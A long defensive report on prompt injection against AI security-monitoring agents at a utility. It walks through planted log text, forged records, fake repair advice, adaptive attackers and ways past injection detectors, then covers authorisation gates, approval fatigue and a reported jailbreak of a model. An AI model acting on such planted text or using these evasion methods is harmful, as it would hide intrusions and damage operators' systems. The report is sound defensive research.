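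Adding a defence sometimes made attacks more successful. Marking the fields cut the success rate of false-authority attacks on the labelling task from 68 to 15 percent, but the rate was 22 percent with the filter added and 33 percent with fixed answers. The margin of error is seven to nine points, so the filter may have made no difference, but the rise to 33 percent is probably real. Fixed answers limit what the model can write, but by then it has already read the false claim. Tarnwick should therefore test the exact combination of defences it plans to use, on each task separately.

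Tarnwick chose summaries as its cautious first step because they move no equipment, but they were the easiest output to corrupt because they leave the model the most freedom. A label answers one question about one entry, while a summary also involves choosing what to mention, what to leave out and how much doubt to express. An attacker can therefore succeed without getting the model to state that the entry is harmless. When imitated formatting was used with no defence in place, none of the summaries explicitly called the entry "benign", but 96 percent left out the attack, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act. Software that searched the summaries for false verdicts would have missed nearly all of these failures.

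The study is limited because it used one model and invented logs, and because the attackers could not learn from their failures. None of the 48 conditions tested the malicious entries without planted text, so the study did not directly measure how often the model would have missed them without it. The zero miss rates for disguised orders suggest that it would rarely have missed them, at least on attacks this obvious.

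### Planted text that suggests a repair

Attackers can plant text to hide an attack or to get the operator to damage its own systems. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues tested the second use on AI agents for IT operations (AIOps) in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, a paper for the 2026 USENIX Security conference. In their tests, the attacker could reach only the public side of an application and knew nothing about the agent behind it.

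The attacker first uses simple scanning tools to find out what software the application runs. He then sends many faulty requests, each containing a plausible cause for the resulting errors and a matching repair. The errors trigger an alert that starts the agent, which finds the text while investigating. In the paper's detailed example, the attacker blamed an outdated web server and recommended an upgrade from a software source that he would control. The agent retrieved several sets of measurements, then found the planted text in the server's logs and accepted both the cause and the repair. It also looked up the server's exact version number and added it to the diagnosis, which made the false explanation look well researched.

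The researchers tried to get agents to make three harmful repairs (installing from the attacker's source, going back to a version with known flaws, and weakening a security setting) on three applications, using two agent designs and two models. They ran each of the 36 combinations five times, and the attack succeeded in about 90 percent of the 180 trials. The rate was 96 percent with GPT-4o and 84 percent with the newer GPT-4.1. It was still 82 percent on the hardest application to attack, which recorded only web addresses and so garbled the hostile text. A trial counted as a success when the agent's proposed or executed repair matched the attacker's, so where a person has to approve repairs, the attacker would still need that person's approval.

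Stock prompt-injection phrases were far less effective than the tailored text. The researchers placed ten of them before the same repairs and ran each three times in the set-up that was easiest to attack, and none of the attacks succeeded. The agent identified the text as malicious in over half the runs. Stock phrases are instructions to abandon the task, which developers train models to resist, while the tailored text gives the model a quick way to finish it.

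Tarnwick faces this risk mostly under the later plan, in which the model proposes configuration changes. A milder form exists from the start, because a summary can pass on a false cause to an engineer who then looks up the repair alone.

### False data with no instruction in it

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies text that, unlike a planted repair, supplies false facts without recommending anything. The paper divides the data an agent reads into trusted data, which the software generated itself (such as the sender of an email), and untrusted data, which outsiders wrote (such as the email's contents). The attack makes the model mistake untrusted data for trusted data.

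Suppose a visitor to Tarnwick's website gives a very long browser name. Partway through, the name contains punctuation like that between log records, followed by a fake record of a real Tarnwick engineer acknowledging and closing the event. Ordinary software reads all of this as one record with a strange browser name, but the model may read it as two records and report that an engineer has dealt with the event.

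Ordinary software relies on exact punctuation, so programmers have long protected it by altering the dangerous characters in outsiders' text. This protection largely fails with a language model, which recognises a record by its overall appearance. Choi and colleagues fooled GPT-5.2 about as often with curly quotation marks or dollar signs as with closer copies of the real punctuation. In JSON, a common log format, false data misled six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in 31 to 43 percent of attempts.

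In a wider test of agents using GPT-5.2 with no added defence, injected instructions succeeded in 0.2 percent of attempts and false data succeeded in 49.1 percent. The researchers also got three coding assistants on the market, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to run a stranger's command by forging a comment from a software project's maintainer. The assistants asked the user for permission first, but described the command as the maintainer's fix, so the user had little reason to refuse. An engineer at Tarnwick who relies on the model's own explanation when approving a proposal could be misled in the same way.

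False statements can also become more credible when they are summarised. In tests that Shah and Kathrotia cite, software that condensed an agent's memories often kept a claim but dropped the qualifications about its source. This happened in 48 of 49 combinations of model and memory system, and labelling each memory with its source's authority stopped the unauthorised actions that had followed. At Tarnwick, a username that a stranger entered in a failed login on Monday could appear in the weekly report as "planned maintenance on Monday", with no sign that the failed login was the only evidence.

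### How far the older figures still hold

Pasquini and colleagues first posted their results in August 2025, and developers have since replaced both tested models several times. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) reports the test of a current model that is closest to Tarnwick's situation. Canale built a simulated company network, added attacks to it, and had Google's Gemini 4 and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite decide which security alerts to close and which to pass to an analyst.

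Fixed phrases that gave the model instructions caused Flash-Lite to close one attack but did not cause Gemini 4 to close any. Canale then used another AI model as an adaptive attacker. This model wrote text for fields that an intruder would control in a real attack, received only the verdict, and tried again. The texts that worked were cover stories. In one, a team had supposedly authorised a debugging tool for an urgent fix. Another disguised a command as a routine health check, and a third quoted a ticket number.

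| | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks closed with no planted text | 19 of 46 | 4 of 28 |
| Share of the rest closed after one attempt | 22% | 17% |
| Share closed after all attempts | 56% (eight attempts) | 17% (four attempts) |

Gemini 4 was harder to mislead, and extra attempts did not help the attacker. But the 17 percent rate comes from four of 24 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 5 to 37 percent. The attacker was a small model on a limited budget, and a determined person might do better. Gemini 4 also closed four attacks that nobody had tried to hide, so some of its failures had nothing to do with planted text.

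The newer results therefore follow the same broad pattern as the older ones. Direct orders rarely worked on GPT-4o-mini, and that has not changed. Text that passes for something legitimate, such as a record, a colleague's note or a routine task, still works, though apparently less often on the best models. The 68, 96 and 90 percent figures apply only to the models and set-ups tested, so Tarnwick should not use them in a risk assessment as estimates for a model it buys in 2026. The newer figures do not settle the question for summaries either, because Canale tested decisions on alerts, and Choi and colleagues mostly tested questions and office tasks.

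### Defences on the model's input and output

Tarnwick can change what the model reads, or check the text before the model reads it. The results below come from different attacks and models, so a lower figure does not necessarily mean a better defence.

| Defence | Attack and source | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark fields as untrusted data | Four kinds of text, Pandey and Bhujang | Success falls from 26.6% to 17.3% | Not measured |
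| Three programs that detect injection | Planted repairs, Pasquini and colleagues | Two catch nothing, one catches 15% | No false alarms |
| Replace outsiders' text with labels | Planted repairs, Pasquini and colleagues | No attack succeeds | One more failed run in 36 |
| Add random codes to field names | False data, Choi and colleagues | Success falls from 49.1% to 28.7% | Tasks completed fall from 86.5% to 83.3% |
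| Track the source of every value | False data, Choi and colleagues | No attack succeeds | Tasks completed fall to 36.5% |

Detection programs are the easiest of these defenses to buy but the least useful against tailored text. Developers train them on known attack phrases, which a cover story or false record doesn't contain. One program from Meta caught none of the 108 false-data attacks that Choi and colleagues tried. A program that checked whether the agent's actions matched the user's request stopped few attacks, because the agent was still doing what the user had asked, but with false facts.

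The monitoring software can add an unpredictable code to the name of each real field, so the model can ignore forged fields, which lack the code. In simple questions about JSON data, this cut the attack success rate to 3 percent or less. It worked less well in longer tasks because the attacker could add a whole false item to a list, and the model counted it along with the rest. An attacker could add a false alarm to a summary of last night's alarms in the same way.

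Replacing outsiders' text is the most promising method for part of Tarnwick's work. To find where outsiders can write, the operator first sends a unique marker through every public entry point and searches all the telemetry for it. Software then replaces whatever appears in those places with a stable label, such as "username 12". The model can still see that username 12 failed to log in forty times, but it never sees the actual name. Pasquini and colleagues needed between 12 and 132 templates per application for this. The method protects only the places the search found, so Tarnwick would have to repeat the search whenever it installs or updates software.

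The method seems to reduce the agent's performance very little, but the researchers measured this on faults such as a wrong port number, where a visitor's words are irrelevant, and with an agent that solved only half the tasks even without the method. In security work, the visitor's words are often the evidence. Replacing the page address in the earlier example would remove both the planted text and the database command. Tarnwick could use the method fully for equipment alarms. For security logs, an ordinary rule-based detector could check the original text and pass its finding to the model, for example that the address matches a rule for database attacks.

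*Agentic Cloud Decoys* recommends a similar division. The software keeps fields the provider generated separate from fields a client supplied, and shortens and marks the client's text before the model sees it. This is sound practice, but the results for marked fields and altered punctuation suggest it will not be enough alone. Shah and Kathrotia point out that one entry from an outsider can make a summary of both kinds of text untrustworthy, and that summarising each kind separately avoids this. Tarnwick's morning report could have one part drawn only from its own equipment and another, clearly labelled, that includes what outsiders wrote.

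Canale's best results came from limiting which alerts the model could close. Alerts with a high risk score went directly to analysts, and the model could close others only if it stated a confidence of at least 90 percent. As a result, 80 percent of the attacks that the earlier stages had detected reached analysts regardless of the model's answer. The adaptive attacker hid none of the seven attacks it targeted. Twice it got an alert closed, but each time the attack had also set off another alert that the attacker could not influence. With only seven attacks, this result is compatible with a true success rate as high as 35 percent.

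### What a success rate means for one deployment

How often an attacker succeeds depends on how many log entries he has to hide and how many attempts he gets, so the success rate for a single entry is not enough to estimate it.

Suppose an intrusion leaves five log entries, each with a false claim of authority, and an undefended model labels them one at a time. If each entry has a 0.68 chance of being labeled "harmless", as in Pandey and Bhujang's test, and the results are independent, the chance that all five are labeled harmless is 0.68⁵, or about 15 percent. In the other 85 percent of cases, the model flags at least one entry, which may be enough to make an analyst look at the rest.

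Suppose instead that the attacker needs only one success in 20 attempts, and each attempt succeeds at the defended average rate of 11.8 percent. The chance that every attempt fails is (1 − 0.118)²⁰, or about 8 percent, so the attacker has about a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once. This is far better than in the first case, even though each attempt is much less likely to mislead the model.

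The first calculation fits a deployment in which the model labels entries separately and any "malicious" label prompts human review. The second fits one in which a single mistake is enough to cause harm and the attacker can fail without consequence. For example, one false ticket can make an unapproved change look legitimate, and an engineer needs to apply a harmful repair only once. Either calculation can fit a morning summary. If the intrusion shows up in several independent parts of the summary, the attacker has to hide it in every one, but if the summary condenses the whole night into one paragraph, a single success may be enough.

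Both results assume independence, which is doubtful here. Five entries making the same false claim in the same prompt will tend to succeed or fail together, and if they always did, the 15 percent would become 68 percent. In the second case, dependence would help the defender. If a model always gives the same answer to identical text, sending that text 20 times amounts to one attempt, and the attacker's chance stays at 11.8 percent. But a sensible attacker would change the text each time, so the true figure is probably closer to 92 percent.

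Tarnwick can substantially reduce the risk in the second case without making the model harder to mislead. Suppose the security staff notice a quarter of the failed attempts and shut the attacker out when they do. On each attempt, the attacker then has an 11.8 percent chance of success and about a 22 percent chance of discovery, and his overall chance of success falls from 92 percent to about 35 percent. Planted text in a log is evidence of an attack, so the monitoring software should raise an alarm when the model or a filter finds some.

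### Attackers who adapt

If the model recognises every equipment fault in a few hundred trials, the result supports a claim about its failure rate, provided that future faults resemble those in the test. Hostile text is harder to test this way because an attacker may search for wording that misleads the model. If 300 planted texts fail to mislead it, Tarnwick has learned something about similar texts but very little about one that an attacker might write because those failed.

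In the AIOps study, all 30 attempts using stock phrases failed, but text written for the purpose succeeded nearly every time on the same application. An operator who tested only the stock phrases might have claimed a success rate below 10 percent. *Agentic AI Security*, a survey by Chhabra, Datta and colleagues (2025), cites earlier work in which attackers who adapted got past eight different defences half the time.

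Unlike Canale's attackers, real attackers cannot see Tarnwick's summaries, though they may learn something from whether anyone blocks their address. More usefully, they can rent the same model, imitate a utility's logs and practise as often as they like before sending Tarnwick a single request. An operator that uses a publicly sold model therefore cannot count on limiting the number of attempts.

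### A test protocol for Tarnwick

The people who wrote the model's instructions should not write the attacks, since they will tend to test what they have already thought of. Tarnwick's security analysts write the first set, because they know what a genuine maintenance note looks like there. An outside tester who has not seen the instructions writes a second. When a text fails to mislead the model, a program has another AI model rewrite it based on the verdict and tries again, up to 20 times per case. Canale paid less than a cent per decision even with Gemini 4. At that price, 60 cases with 20 attempts each would cost about eleven dollars, though summaries of a whole night would cost more.

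Testers may write only in fields that a real attacker could reach, and the marker search should confirm the list.

| Field | Who can write in it | Use in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Page address and browser name on the public website | Anyone | Free text, up to the length that the server records |
| Username on the remote-access server | Anyone who can reach the login page | Free text |
| Name that a laptop gives when it joins the network | Visitors and contractors on site | Free text |
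| Ticket descriptions and shift notes | Staff, contractors and the model itself | Free text, in a separate test for insiders |
| Device names on the OT network | Someone already inside it | Free text, in a separate test for intruders |
| Time and sender's address that the server adds | Nobody outside | Unchanged, though testers may imitate them in other fields |

The engineers run each case twice, once with the planted text and once without it, to separate deception from ordinary error. Some models give different answers to the same input, so the engineers should run each version several times. The test set also needs harmless cases that look suspicious, such as real maintenance with a valid ticket number. Otherwise a model that called everything an attack would get a perfect score.

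Tarnwick should decide before the first run what counts as a failure. For a summary, it is a failure if the model:

- leaves out the attack, or describes it as less serious than it does without the planted text
- gives a cause or an approval for which the only evidence is text that an outsider could have written
- merges a false record with the real ones
- recommends a repair, or recommends doing nothing, because the planted text suggested it

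Two people who know what the testers planted should score the summaries. If Tarnwick uses an AI model to score them, people should check a sample by hand, as Pasquini and colleagues did with about a tenth of their runs. The results should include the success rate after one, five and 20 attempts, for each task and for the most successful kind of text, because an overall average would hide the attack that a real intruder would choose.

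A model can meet any pass mark and still be misled by the next hostile text, and a persistent tester will probably find one that works. For every successful attack, the engineers should therefore check whether control room staff would still have learned of the intrusion from the alarm list, a rule-based detector or a second alert. If the planted text removed the only sign of the intrusion, the model should not do that task until Tarnwick has added another warning sign.

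## Limiting the actions the model can carry out

A persistent attacker will probably find text that misleads the model, so Tarnwick has to limit what a misled model can do. The main principle is that the model only proposes actions, and separate software approves or rejects them by checking records that an attacker cannot write to. For example, an attacker who plants a log entry saying that a manager approved a change still cannot alter the approval field in Tarnwick's change system.

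Telling the model never to act without approval is much weaker than having software block unapproved actions, because the model may not obey. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of instruction files for AI agents in which 84 to 96 percent of the security rules had no matching control in the surrounding software.

### One change through an authorisation gate

Suppose an engineer finds port 3389 open on firewall FW-12 in Tarnwick's billing office, where nobody needs it. A port is a numbered entry point for network traffic, and people use this one to control Windows computers remotely.

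1. The engineer writes change request 4471, to close port 3389 on FW-12 on Tuesday between 22:00 and 23:00.
2. A second engineer approves it under her own login, in the field that the model cannot write to.
3. At 22:10 on Tuesday, the model sends the authorisation gate the change number, the device and the exact command. The model has no password for the firewall itself.
4. The gate looks up request 4471 in the change system and compares each item. It ignores any explanation from the model.
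5. If everything matches, the gate applies the command with its own password, marks the approval as used and logs the change. Otherwise it refuses, logs the reason and alerts an engineer.

| Check | Trusted record | Example of a request the gate refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Change number | 4471 | A number that appears only in a log entry |
| Approval status | Approved by a second engineer | A draft that a shift note describes as approved |
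| Device | FW-12 | FW-21 |
| Exact change | Close port 3389 | Open port 3389 |
| Maintenance window | Tuesday, 22:00 to 23:00 | The same command at 02:00 on Wednesday |

The approval record has to contain the exact command, since almost any command would fit an approval to "tidy up remote access". Off-the-shelf software may not check that the model's command matches the approved one. Shah and Kathrotia cite an audit of three agent frameworks, which found that all three controlled which tools an agent could use but did not, by default, check the values in each request. With such a framework, a model allowed to change firewall FW-12 could open the port it was supposed to close.

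The gate marks the approval as used because an agent that retries a task or restarts after a crash could otherwise repeat the approved action. Repetition does no harm when the action is closing a port, but it might when the action is raising a limit by 5 percent. The gate should also check the record at each request. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by ASD's ACSC and five other agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, warns that attackers can exploit an outdated "allow" decision. If the second engineer withdraws her approval at 22:05, a gate that last checked at 22:00 would still close the port.

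### How the gate compares with other defences

Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues (2026), in *NetInjectBench*, compared a gate of this kind with five other defences and with no defence. They wrote 130 scenarios in which a model reads a ticket, alert, log or chat message and chooses one of six simulated tools. Four tools look things up, one opens a ticket and one changes a configuration. The scenarios were of four kinds:

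- 40 ordinary tasks with no attack
- 40 obvious attacks, in which the text tells the model to ignore policy or skip approval
- 40 plausible attacks, such as a forged approval or an urgent notice from a vendor
- 10 configuration changes with a genuine approval on record

The scenarios tested three small open models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama3.1-8B and Mistral-7B) in a total of 240 trials with attacks and 30 with approved changes. An action counted as unsafe if it changed a configuration without verified approval or exposed sensitive details of the network's layout.

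Three of the five defences changed the prompt. One warned the model that text in tickets and logs carries no authority, another repeated the warning after the text, and the third marked where the text began and ended. The fourth used a second call to the same model to judge the proposed action without seeing the attacker's text. The fifth was a fixed block list that prevented all configuration changes.

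| Defence | Unsafe actions, obvious attacks | Unsafe actions, plausible attacks | Unsafe actions, all attacks | Approved changes carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 97.5% | 82.5% | 30 of 30 |
| Warning | 13.4% | 37.8% | 25.6% | 30 of 30 |
| Repeated warning | 10.8% | 32.5% | 21.7% | Not tested |
| Marked text | 8.3% | 28.3% | 18.3% | Not tested |
| Second model as judge | 5% | 15% | 10% | Not tested |
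| Fixed block list | 5% | 5% | 5% | 0 of 30 |
| Authorisation gate | 0% | 0% | 0% | 30 of 30 |

The effectiveness of the prompt-level defences depended heavily on the model. With marked text, attacks still produced unsafe actions in 48.75 percent of trials with Qwen but only 1.25 percent with Llama. Tarnwick therefore could not assume that thoroughly tested instructions would work as well after a change of model.

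The block list stopped only configuration changes, so its 12 remaining failures were all disclosures of the network's layout. The gate also restricted reads that would reveal the layout. Tarnwick's gate should restrict them too, since network diagrams may be protected information under CIP.

The second model did worse than the gate partly because it had no access to the approval records, so it could judge only whether an action seemed reasonable. A more elaborate judge can do better. *AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a second model to check whether the tool suits the agent's role, whether the action serves the user's request, and whether details such as the recipient match that request. Attack success fell to 0.65 percent, and the agents completed only slightly fewer tasks. But the attacks were standard and handwritten, and when the judge rejects an action, the agent's second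 attempt goes ahead unchecked. A judge like this could help Tarnwick with actions that have no approval record, such as deciding which logs to read.

### What zero unsafe actions in 240 shows

The zero result follows almost automatically from the test's design, because no attack scenario had a valid approval on record and the gate refuses any configuration change without one. The trials mainly confirm that the software enforces this rule without stopping legitimate work. Shayoni and colleagues also tested the rule by corrupting the records of the ten approved changes in nine ways, such as naming the wrong device, giving an expired window or omitting the change number. The gate refused all 90 corrupted versions and allowed the ten valid ones.

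The reported 95 percent upper bound on the rate of unsafe actions is 1.58 percent. This treats the 240 trials as independent, although they are the same 80 scenarios run on three models. Counting only 80 trials raises the bound to about 4.6 percent. Neither figure is the chance that an attacker gets past Tarnwick's gate. Software like this produces the same output for the same input every time, so an attacker who finds a gap can use it repeatedly.

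The test also assumed that the records were genuine and accurate. At Tarnwick, an intruder who steals an approver's password could create a valid approval, and an engineer could enter the wrong device by mistake. The change system therefore needs at least as much protection as the equipment it controls. The gate in the test checked only that a change number was present, which is too weak because a model can easily supply one. Tarnwick's gate should use the number to look up the record.

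Each scenario had only one step, while a real agent may take dozens of steps and read new text at each one. The gate would still check every change, however the model arrived at it. But it checks each change separately, and two properly approved changes can do harm together. For example, if one takes the main network link down for repairs and another restarts the backup link, running both at 22:10 cuts off the office.

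Frontier models would probably have made far fewer unsafe choices than these three. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a July 2026 test in which an outside company tried 72 planted-instruction attacks ten times each on coding agents. Without extra safeguards, the attacks succeeded 0.09 percent of the time on average against recent Claude models and 19 percent of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic commissioned the test, and the results may not carry over to false claims, which misled GPT-5.2 far more often than planted instructions did in Choi and colleagues' tests. A better model gives the gate fewer unsafe actions to block, but Tarnwick should keep the gate anyway. It adds negligible computing time, since checking and recording an action took about 22 millionths of a second in Shah and Kathrotia's trial. Most of the expense is the staff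 time spent keeping the change records accurate.

Tarnwick's gate should alert someone when it refuses an action. The tested gate instead replaced the refused action with a harmless one, usually fetching logs, and the scoring counted this as useful. That substitution explains most of the gate's 99 percent usefulness score under attack. In a control room, quietly fetching logs would hide an attempt to open a firewall.

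### What the gate cannot catch

The gate cannot stop a harmful change that has been properly approved, because it checks whether an authorised person approved that exact change, not whether the change is safe. For example, an attacker's text could lead the model to blame a billing fault on the firewall's software and recommend an older version with a known flaw. If an engineer requests that change and a colleague approves it, it will pass every check.

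Fixed limits would catch some of these cases, but only the mistakes that somebody foresaw. The gate could refuse a change, even one with a valid approval, if it would install a software version listed as flawed or move a setting outside a range that engineers chose in advance.

The gate does not stop a false summary, because a summary requests no action. Shayoni and colleagues did not measure misleading explanations. Tarnwick's first stage consists mostly of summaries, so the gate will add little protection until the model starts proposing changes.

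### What an approver needs to see

In both cases, a person has to notice the mistake. An approver who sees only the model's explanation can do little more than judge whether it sounds plausible, and an attacker who has misled the model may have influenced the explanation too.

Seeing the raw command may not help a reviewer judge whether an action is safe. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 failure reports involving AI agents and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt gave too little information, typically because it showed a command without its effect on the user's files. A short command to run a script looks routine, but approving it allows everything in the script to run.

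Tarnwick's approval screen should therefore take the following from sources other than the model:

- the current setting beside the proposed one, read from the device
- the practical effect, for example that nobody will be able to control the billing computers remotely
- the original log lines and readings behind the diagnosis, with a mark on any text that an outsider could have written
- the systems that depend on the device, and any crew working on them
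- the way to reverse the change and the time this takes

All this information can become a burden. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described giving up on reviewing their agents' actions because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. The screen should show the two settings and any warnings at the top, with the rest one click away.

### How approval weakens with volume

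People who supervise automated systems tend to trust the output too much and stop forming their own view, a habit known as automation bias. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how repeated approval requests can then lead reviewers to approve by reflex, and how they may eventually lose the skills they need to judge the work. This can go on for a long time before anything visibly fails.

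Anthropic tested how often people refuse dangerous commands in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

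Anthropic published these figures to justify making the automatic check the default, and the testers had nothing at stake. An engineer who will have to explain a power cut would probably be more careful. Still, a second approver would not fix a catch rate this low. Two people who each catch 13.6 percent and work independently would together catch about 25 percent, and fewer if the second assumes the first has looked properly. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

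Letting people set rules in advance does not necessarily help. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people without software backgrounds as they supervised a simulated assistant that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for. People who were asked to approve each action let through about 40 percent of those seven. Those who first wrote standing rules saw fewer prompts but let through about 60 percent. They had mostly chosen the rule "ask me", then approved the actions when asked. A person had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group. Tarnwick's engineers should therefore decide beforehand which changes are never allowed and have the gate block them.

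Asking people for fewer, larger decisions may also help. Anthropic's users approved 97 percent of individual permission prompts but rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude presented. These rates suggest that users read plans more closely than prompts, but they do not measure how well users spot danger, since many of the rejections may have been a matter of taste. The gate lets a Tarnwick engineer consider request 4471 once, during the day, so that nobody has to approve anything at 22:10.

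An attacker might try to exhaust the people who approve the model's proposals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to cause approval fatigue or to show reviewers a harmless-looking summary. An outsider could set off 200 false alarms so that the model proposes 200 changes, with a harmful one hidden among them. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues for treating attention as limited, since a reviewer can carefully check five requests a day but not five hundred. Tarnwick should cap the number of proposals per shift and have unreviewed proposals expire.

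Managers also need to know whether the approvers are still paying attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in the agent's output, rotating staff between tasks, and not letting anyone approve work they benefit from. Tarnwick could plant two bad proposals a month for each approver and set the gate to block them even if the approver accepts them. Catching all 24 in a year would be weak evidence, supporting only the claim that the approver misses fewer than about 12 percent of bad proposals, but missing both in the first month would be a clear warning.

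### Other limits and their costs

Tarnwick can limit the model in five other ways, most of them useful from the first day. The joint guidance from CISA and its partners gives no prices for such measures, so the drawbacks listed below are mainly extra work and lost convenience.

| Control | What it limits | Main cost | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | Changes to settings and deletion of records | Staff carry out every follow-up themselves | Summaries and proposals |
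| Separate credentials | How far an attacker can get by taking over one function | More accounts to manage, and a new point of failure | All levels |
| One-way data link | Commands travelling back into the OT network | Special equipment, and no way to request missing data | Summaries and proposals about OT |
| Rate limits | Floods of tickets, proposals or changes | Delays to legitimate work in a storm | Tickets, proposals and actions |
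| Reversible changes | How long a bad setting stays in place | Backups, rehearsals and slower changes | Actions on IT |

Read-only access takes the least work of the five measures because it mostly means not granting permissions. It does not prevent leaks or false summaries. The model also needs an exception so that it can open tickets. Tarnwick can let it create visibly labeled tickets but not close them or edit anyone else's.

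With separate credentials, the model has its own accounts, with different ones for reading security logs and interpreting grid alarms. ASD's ACSC recommends credentials that expire when a job is complete, and no write access to logs. Its guidance gives the example of an agent with broad permission to install updates. An insider asks it to apply a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow this, even though the insider's do not. An agent with permission only to install updates could not have deleted them. However, if the service that issues short-lived credentials fails, the model stops working.

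The joint guidance favors one-way transfer out of OT, through a staging area that keeps an audit record. In the strictest version, the equipment on the OT side can only transmit, so a hijacked model has no route back to a substation. The model also cannot request another reading from the substation, which is a drawback because Bi and colleagues found that models diagnose faults better when they choose what to examine. Tarnwick can recover much of the benefit by exporting telemetry to a store outside the OT network and letting the model search it. But a larger store costs more to run and holds more data that an intruder could steal.

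Rate limits are easy to add, but the right number is hard to choose. A limit of 20 tickets an hour is generous on a quiet night but may be too low in an ice storm, when the model is most useful. Staff, not the model, should be able to raise the limit. The alarm list must keep working when the model reaches its limit.

A change is reversible only if its effects can be undone. Tarnwick can restore a firewall's old settings in seconds, but restoring a file cannot undo a power cut or repair a burnt-out transformer. Shah and Kathrotia note that submitted forms and sent messages cannot be recalled either, and cite research in which holding external actions until they were checked reduced irreversible mistakes. For firewalls, Tarnwick could restore the old settings automatically unless an engineer confirms the new ones within ten minutes. It should also delete the record of the failed attempt from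 the model's stored notes, or the model may propose the same change again.

Tarnwick can therefore start with read-only access, separate credentials, a one-way link from OT and a limit on tickets. When the model starts proposing changes, it needs permission to write drafts in the change system, and the approvers need their new screen. If Tarnwick later lets it act on office IT, every change should go through the gate and be reversible. ASD's ACSC advises using AI agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Closing an unused port in the billing office might qualify, but opening one would not. The one-way link prevents the model from acting in OT.

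## Deciding what a reported jailbreak means for the deployment

Tarnwick can test its own deployment and limit the model's tools, but it cannot control what others do with the same model. Someone will eventually report a jailbreak of that model, and a regulator or customer will ask what Tarnwick did about it. In June 2026, a jailbreak report led the US government to restrict a leading model three days after its launch, although many security experts doubted that the jailbreak had produced anything dangerous.

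### The Fable 5 episode

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June. As with the later versions, Fable was on general sale. Mythos, which had fewer safeguards, went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had told the government about the release several times in advance and nobody had objected.

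On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report by its researchers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that the researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and that the model had identified a number of software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government then gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and did not provide any details of the threat.

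The formal order arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic now needed a licence to export or transfer either model to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone that night.

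Over the next two weeks Anthropic worked with the government and Amazon, and trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests than the old one. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that these organisations run and defend critical infrastructure. A utility might therefore have regained the restricted model before the public one.

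The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. Customers regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, after nearly three weeks without it.

### What the government and Anthropic disagreed about

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the official reason in his letter to Anthropic. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models. According to Fortune (2026), White House adviser David Sacks said that a highly credible partner had found the jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model. A source familiar with the government's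 thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness".

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call," according to S&P Global (2026). He confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the decision and said the law did not require them to. Just Security objected that private directives to one company leave industry and the public uninformed about the threat.

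Anthropic first replied the same evening, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It called the jailbreak narrow and wrote that the demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor, previously known flaws. The account of 30 June mentioned exploit code, which the statement had not, and gave better evidence from trials of the same tasks on less capable models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

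Katie Moussouris, founder of the security firm Luta Security, appears to be the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report by mid-June. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she concluded that the researchers had asked for ordinary defensive work and that this was not a bypass. She also thought that removing the capability would make the model worse at fixing software. Anthropic chose her as a reader, but she said in an Atlantic interview quoted by Willison (2026) that the company was not paying her.

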